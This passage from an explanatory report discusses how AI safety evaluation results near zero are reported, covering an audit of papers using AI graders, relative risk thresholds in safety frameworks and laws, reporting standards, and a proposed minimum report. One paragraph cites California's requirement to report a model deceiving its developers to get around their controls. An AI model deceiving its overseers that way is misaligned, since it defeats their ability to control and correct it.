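Some of the missing numbers may be in longer technical reports. But most journalists and officials read the summary, and the coverage of DeepSeek shows that they tend to repeat the figure in it. Adding both rates to a sentence takes a few words, as CAISI showed with its jailbreak result.

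### An audit of research papers

Nobody seems to have audited system cards in this way on a larger scale, but Anand has measured what research papers disclose. His searches found 628 papers from 2024 to 2026, and he drew a random sample of 320. An AI model successfully coded 312 of them, of which 227 compared AI systems using another AI model as the grader. The percentages in the table are shares of those 227 papers.

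| What the paper states | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Which model did the grading | 91.2% |
| Number of test items | 70.0% |
| Any measure of uncertainty | 45.8% |
| Exact version of the grading model | 38.8% |
| Whether the evaluation was repeated | 19.8% |
| Control for the order of the two replies | 15.9% |

The caption of Anand's table gives the number of papers as 92, but the text gives 227 and describes how he arrived at that number. With 227 papers, sampling error is modest, and the 95% interval for the 19.8% figure is about 15% to 25%.

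Errors by the coding model matter more for some rows than for others. Human coders found that 16.7% of the papers they checked stated whether the evaluation was repeated, close to the automated figure of 20.0% in the same comparison. The share reporting uncertainty ranged from 46% to 67% depending on who coded the papers. The claim that fewer than one in four papers mention repetition is therefore well supported, but the claim that fewer than half report uncertainty is not.

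Anand also checked whether the reported improvements were large enough for their benchmarks to detect. He recovered 157 improvements from the papers but excluded 44 because he couldn't convert their scales, in some cases because the paper never stated the range. Of the remaining 113, 17 were on MT-Bench, the chat benchmark. Their median was 0.17 points on a five-point scale, and all 17 were below 0.54 points, the smallest improvement he estimated the benchmark can reliably detect with one grader.

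The 17 improvements may still be real. A real improvement can be too small for a test to confirm, and Anand measured the detection limit with his own choice of graders and scoring instructions. But readers of those papers can't tell a real gain from noise, and most of the papers leave out the repeat runs that would help.

The audit provides little direct evidence about laboratories or governments, because it covers papers that use AI graders, whether or not their baselines are near zero. A company's system card also has different readers from a paper and no journal reviewers. The audit does show that incomplete reporting isn't limited to companies with something to sell.

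### Thresholds worded as increases

Many safety frameworks and laws raise a version of the same problem because they define danger as an increase. In early 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set its first threshold for biological and similar weapons at a "substantial increase" in a poorly resourced attacker's ability to cause mass casualties, but it did not quantify "substantial".

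Suppose one model triples an attacker's chance of success from 1 in 10 million to 3 in 10 million, and another raises it from 1% to 1.2%. The first increase is larger in relative terms, but the second adds 10,000 times as much to the chance of success. In September 2025 Google DeepMind changed the wording to "additional expected harm at severe scale", which suggests the absolute increase. That is the better basis for decisions about public danger, but calculating it requires an estimate of the real baseline, which no uplift study provides.

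The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is unusually specific about the baseline. A model reaches the threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices "meaningful" help beyond what they could do with the tools available in 2021. Fixing the date keeps small increases from one model to the next from hiding a large total increase, but it makes a suitable control group harder to arrange each year. The framework doesn't define how much help is "meaningful".

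Anthropic has tried using numbers, including limits on the uplift ratio. Its 2025 policy also had a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which a model would cross if one year of progress matched two years at the average pace from 2018 to 2024. This relative threshold has a stated size, a doubling, and a dated baseline. The baseline is well above zero, so the ratio doesn't have the instability of a ratio with a near-zero baseline, though the pace of progress is hard to measure.

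The European Union's AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" against a moving baseline, as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. A model could therefore fall below the standard just because its rivals improved. The Act also sets a fixed threshold, presuming that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Anyone with the training records can check that number, but it doesn't measure what the model can do.

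California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, mostly sets its limits in absolute terms. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The law excludes information that is publicly available in similar form from a source other than an AI model, so its baseline is in effect the world without AI.

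Part of the same law refers to an increase in risk without giving a baseline. Developers must report certain cases in which a model deceives them to get around their controls, if it does so in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". The law doesn't specify whether the increase is relative to the developer's earlier estimate for that model, to other models or to a world without the model. If a company's risk estimate rose from one in a million to three in a million, the company could argue that the change is immaterial, and a regulator could answer that the risk has tripled.

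## How should a result near the floor be reported?

Anyone who reports a result near zero should give both rates, the counts behind them and the conditions of the test. Together, current AI standards cover most of this, but they are all voluntary and several are drafts. CONSORT pairs relative figures with absolute ones for medical trials, but none of the AI requirements described here does.

### What current standards ask for

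*STREAM (ChemBio)* comes closest to a standard for reporting such results. Version 1, from August 2025, has 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, and a model report earns a point, half a point or nothing on each. To earn half a point on uncertainty, a report must include "an appropriate measure of statistical uncertainty", such as a confidence interval. To earn the full point, it must also give the number of runs. Other criteria cover the number of test items, how evaluators chose any subset, which safeguards were on, and whether anyone compared an automatic grader with human graders. Information published elsewhere doesn't count, so readers need only the report.

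STREAM has no criterion on relative figures. Its sample results table gives differences in percentage points, but a report could earn full marks and still open with a ratio on its own. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies STREAM to three model reports from spring 2025, which were published before the standard existed.

NIST's January 2026 draft guidance on benchmark tests, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (AI 800-2), includes the advice to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results", as quoted in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). Item-level results are especially useful near zero, because they show whether six successes came from six tasks or from one.

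A companion report from February 2026, NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions, which has a larger interval. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of 200 tasks and succeeds six times, always on the same task. Its success rate is 0.3%. The standard error is about 0.08 percentage points if that rate describes only those 200 tasks, but about 0.3 points, almost four times as large, if it is an estimate for similar tasks. A developer should therefore say which of the two an interval describes.

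NIST is less demanding about public documentation. Its July 2026 draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), recommends including evaluation results in a model's documentation but makes confidence intervals optional.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), also from July, gives firmer guidance. The network has ten members, including the US, the UK and the European Union. Its guide tells evaluators to report uncertainty, use the same scoring criteria and graders for every model, and check automatic graders against human judgments. Comparison scores, such as those of human experts, "should themselves be statistically robust". The guide leaves out safeguard tests and uplift studies, and covers AI agents only in part.

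As a rule of thumb, the guide recommends using 70% to 80% of the items to adjust prompts and settings, and keeping 20% to 30% for the final result. This split needs care near the floor, because on a 200-task benchmark it leaves only 40 to 60 tasks for the final result, and a model with a 5% success rate would solve two or three of them. When successes are rare, it makes more sense to decide first how many baseline successes the final result needs, and to tune on the remaining items.

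Developers can comply with the AI Act by following the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) or by other means, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. According to the International Network, an appendix to the Code requires model evaluations to demonstrate "internal validity, external validity, and reproducibility". Internal validity means that the test supports its own conclusion. A ratio fails this requirement if the old model had one try and the new model had ten. External validity means that the result holds outside the test. These principles would rule out many bad ratios, but they don't specify which numbers a developer should report.

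MLCommons, an industry group that builds benchmarks, chose an absolute measure for its jailbreak benchmark. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) defines the measure, called the "resilience gap", as the share of safe replies to ordinary test prompts minus the share when the same prompts include a jailbreak. The October 2025 version (0.5) is a draft, and MLCommons planned version 1.0 for early 2026.

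A difference suits this test because false alarms, where the grader marks safe replies as harmful, affect it less than they affect a ratio. Goel and colleagues explain that the grader's designers tuned it to avoid passing harmful replies as safe, which tends to produce more false alarms. The difference alone doesn't show the starting rate, but MLCommons also grades each condition separately.

### Results with and without safeguards

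FAR.AI, a research organization, argues in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that companies should publish test results from both before and after they add safeguards. The earlier results show what an attacker could gain by getting past the safeguards, and the later ones show how well the safeguards work, provided the testers try to break them.

A low rate with safeguards could mean that the model knows little, or that it is dangerous but well protected. FAR.AI found that OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro both complied with fewer than 15% of dangerous chemistry requests, but on less sensitive questions about related chemistry, o1 scored at least 70% and Gemini 45%. If the safeguards on both models failed, o1 could presumably give an attacker more help. FAR.AI used these questions as a substitute because it couldn't test the models without safeguards, which is a reason for developers to publish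 results from such tests.

Any company that reports how much a safeguard reduces harmful answers must already have both rates, so publishing them requires no further testing.

### A minimum report

Suppose a developer announces that a new filter "cuts harmful answers by 80%". Each row of this table fits that claim.

| Harmful answers before | After | Rates | Difference | 95% interval for the reduction |
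|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 of 1,000 | 80 of 1,000 | 40% to 8% | 32 points | 75% to 84% |
| 25 of 5,000 | 5 of 5,000 | 0.5% to 0.1% | 0.4 points | 48% to 92% |
| 5 of 1,000 | 1 of 1,000 | 0.5% to 0.1% | 0.4 points | −71% to 98% |

A negative reduction is an increase, so the last result is compatible with a filter that raises the rate. Readers can tell the first row from the other two by the rates, but they need the counts or the interval to tell the second from the third.

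A minimum report has eight items, each of which prevents a particular error.

| What to report | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Both rates | Mistaking a fall from 0.5% to 0.1% for one from 40% to 8% |
| The number of events and attempts behind each rate | Trusting a ratio that depends on one or two events |
| The absolute difference, with its interval | Overestimating how many failures the change prevents |
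| The ratio or relative reduction, only beside the first three items and with its own interval | Treating "80%" as exact |
| What the baseline is, and whether testers reran it under the same conditions | Crediting the filter with the effect of new prompts, tools or settings |
| How testers selected the items | Mistaking regression to the mean for progress, or a hard test for ordinary use |
| The grader's error rates for each version | Missing a real change because of false alarms, or seeing one that isn't there |
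| The number of attempts allowed per item | Comparing one try with the best of many |

Counts also solve the rounding problem. A fall from 0.5% to 0.1%, both rounded to one decimal place, could be anywhere from 3-fold to 11-fold, while a fall from 25 of 5,000 to 5 of 5,000 is exactly 5-fold.

The ratio needs its own interval because readers can't calculate one from the interval for the difference. In the second row, the difference is 0.4 percentage points, with an interval of about 0.19 to 0.64. Dividing these limits by the baseline of 0.5% wrongly treats the baseline as exact and gives a reduction of 38% to 128%, but a filter can't remove more than 100% of harmful answers.

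Readers should know if the developer took the baseline rate from an earlier report instead of rerunning the test, because the conditions may have changed.

STREAM asks how well the grader agrees with people, but near zero, high agreement can hide a serious problem. Suppose an AI grader flags 75 of the 5,000 answers from before the change as harmful, and people find that 50 of those are harmless. If the grader also misses one harmful answer, it agrees with people on 99% of the answers, even though two-thirds of those it flagged were harmless. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that STREAM suggests and that allows for chance agreement, would be about 0.5, which is a better warning. The grader's two error rates are more useful still, because readers can use them to correct the result.

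The number of attempts matters because a large reduction on one try can mostly disappear over many. The EU Code requires testers to match what real attackers could do, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). It cites pass@5 results, in which one success in five tries is enough, as an example of this kind of reporting. Princeton researchers add that an average can't show whether a system always fails on the same tasks, which a developer could fix or avoid, or on different tasks each time. Publishing each task's results across repeated runs would show this.

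Developers should also decide before the test which event to count and how many attempts to make. The International Network considers such a plan, called preregistration, best practice. Without one, a developer could try several measures and publish the most flattering, or stop testing as soon as the ratio looks good.

### The headline rewritten

With the numbers in the second row, the full statement could read:

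> In a test with 5,000 harmful requests, the filter cut harmful answers from 25 (0.5%) to 5 (0.1%). This is a fall of 0.4 percentage points (95% interval: 0.2 to 0.6), or 80% (48% to 92%). Testers chose the requests at random from user traffic and tried each one once with the filter and once without it, using the same model and settings in the same week. An AI grader caught 95 of 100 known harmful answers from each version. It also wrongly flagged 50 answers in each run, which people removed.

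Without the human check, the counts would have been 75 and 55, and the apparent reduction only 27%. The grader misses the same share of harmful answers from both versions, so its misses don't change the relative reduction.

A press release could say, "In tests on 5,000 harmful requests, the new filter cut harmful answers from 25 to 5." Readers can calculate both rates, the difference, the ratio and rough intervals from those three numbers. "From 5 to 1 per 1,000" is easier to compare with other results, but a reader might think the test had only 1,000 requests and six harmful answers in total.

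### Special cases

Some results need different wording, because the usual relative figure is undefined or misleading. The intervals in this table are 95% intervals.

| Result | Avoid | Better |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 500 before, 6 of 500 after | "13 times as many" | "Up from none to 6 in 500, a rise of 1.2 points (0.2 to 2.6)" |
| 25 of 5,000 before, 0 of 5,000 after | "Eliminated" | "Down from 25 to none in 5,000; the true rate could still be up to 0.06%" |
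| 5 of 5,000 before, 10 of 5,000 after | "Failures doubled" | "Up from 5 to 10 in 5,000, a ratio of 2 (0.7 to 5.8)" |
| Average rating of 4.5 before, 4.9 after | "80% closer to perfect" | "Up 0.4 on a scale from 1 to 5; 2% of answers still scored 1" |

When the baseline has no events, a developer should either leave out the ratio or give only a lower limit, such as "at least doubled", and name the method used to calculate it. The "13 times" in the table comes from adding half an event to each count. If the ratio matters, the best remedy is to run the old model more times. At a true rate of 0.1%, getting ten baseline events would take about 10,000 attempts.

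When no events occur after the change, the most important number to report is the upper limit on the remaining rate. Here the rule of three puts that limit at 3 ÷ 5,000, or 0.06%. A Bayesian calculation with uniform priors also gives a lower limit on the reduction, with a 95% probability that the filter removed at least 88% of harmful answers. Both limits assume that the requests are independent and that the grader would have noticed a harmful answer.

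When failures are rare, a developer should report failures rather than successes, whether the results are good or bad. A developer who advertised a fall from 25 failures to 5 as an 80% cut can't fairly dismiss a later rise to 10 as a tenth of a percentage point, even if chance could explain the rise. Reporting both results in the same format would make them easy to compare.

A report of scores that aren't probabilities should describe the scale. On a scale with a maximum of 5, a rise from 4.5 to 4.9 is a 9% increase in the score, or an 80% reduction in its distance from the maximum. Neither figure means that harmful answers became 80% rarer. An average of 4.9 could mean that 10% of answers scored 4 and the rest 5, or that 2.5% scored 1 and the rest 5, and the second case may be much more dangerous. The report should also give the share of answers below an acceptable score. As with the marks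 in uplift trials, a ratio of averages makes sense only if the scale has a true zero. Any "±" should be labelled.

### Objections to fuller reporting

Some test details would help attackers. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from a Canadian government department, suggests that evaluators consider withholding datasets with safety-critical information, insights from adversarial testing that could help malicious people, and test sets that might leak into training data. Total counts aren't on that list. Attackers can't tell from "5 of 5,000" which requests worked, and they can already infer from "cut by 80%" that some still do. A breakdown by type of attack is more sensitive because it could show which attacks work best. Developers can publish the totals and give the breakdown to a government institute.

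Counts from real traffic could also reveal commercial secrets, such as how many people use a product or how often they ask about a sensitive subject. A developer can avoid this by testing a random sample of fixed size, such as 5,000 conversations, and publishing those counts instead. Embarrassment about the old failure rate may be a more common worry, but it is a weak reason to withhold the figure, especially if the old model is still on sale, because outsiders can test that model themselves, as FAR.AI did.

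The full statement above takes only three sentences, so it should avoid the problems Amironesei and Dunietz describe. They warn that long, detailed documentation can overwhelm readers and is expensive to maintain, and they suggest separate versions for different audiences. Chandrahas shows that the free tool evalci prints the difference, its interval, a p-value and the number of items on a single line. But evalci computes the interval by resampling, which is unreliable with only a few events, so near the floor a developer should use a score or Bayesian interval instead.

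The cost of a large test depends on the task. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.5% to 0.1%, a developer needs about 2,900 attempts with each version, or 5,800 in all. That costs $58 at one cent per answer, or $116,000 at $20 per run of an AI agent. The minimum report doesn't require a test that large. A developer who can afford only 200 runs can still publish the two counts and the interval for the difference, and leave out the ratio if its interval is too wide to be useful. Partial credit or easier tasks may then provide better evidence of progress.

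Human checking also takes less work than it sounds when events are rare. In the rewritten example, people had to read only the 130 answers that the grader flagged and 200 known harmful ones, instead of all 10,000.

The most serious objection to reporting absolute changes is that small numbers can make readers complacent. If users make 10 million requests of the kind tested each year, a drop of 0.4 percentage points in the rate of harmful answers means 40,000 fewer of them. If a model's success rate on a dangerous task rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, an attacker needs an average of 200 attempts per success instead of 1,000.

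This is a good reason to report the ratio beside the absolute figures. A developer can also translate the rates into consequences, such as expected failures per year or the cost of one success. The yearly figure is valid only if the test resembles real use, as the random sample of traffic in the example does. If the test is deliberately difficult, the developer should say that the rate in ordinary use is unknown.

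### What partial disclosure can achieve

If a developer reports the baseline along with the relative change, as in "down 80% from 0.5%", readers can work out both rates and the difference. If the developer won't give the exact baseline, an upper limit is still useful, since an 80% cut from a rate below 1% prevents fewer than 8 harmful answers per 1,000 requests.

An interval for the ratio can even reveal the approximate counts. A reduction of 80%, with an interval of 48% to 92%, is a risk ratio of 0.2 with an interval of 0.08 to 0.52. On the logarithmic scale, the standard error is

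ln(0.52 ÷ 0.08) ÷ 3.92 = 0.48.

The squared standard error of the log ratio is 0.23. If both runs had the same number of attempts and harmful answers were rare, this is about 1/a + 1/(5a), or 1.2/a, where a is the number of harmful answers after the change. That gives about 5 harmful answers after the change and about 25 before. The interval doesn't show whether the test had 1,000 requests or 100,000, so it can't replace the rates.

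STREAM lets a company show details it can't publish to an independent party, which then confirms in the model report that it has seen them. A government institute could confirm, for example, that the baseline had at least ten events and that testers reran it under the same conditions. MLCommons recommends keeping logs of prompts, responses and settings, with digital fingerprints, so that auditors can check them later. In Europe, regulators can also request information from companies. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2026, and Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the office sent its first formal requests that month.

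FAR.AI proposes that companies at least say whether a model exceeds a danger threshold that they set in advance, as Anthropic did for Claude 3 and 3.5. That prevents a company from moving the threshold after seeing the result. But if the threshold is a 1% success rate, a model at 0.9% and a model at 0.01% would both be reported as below it, although the first succeeds 90 times as often.
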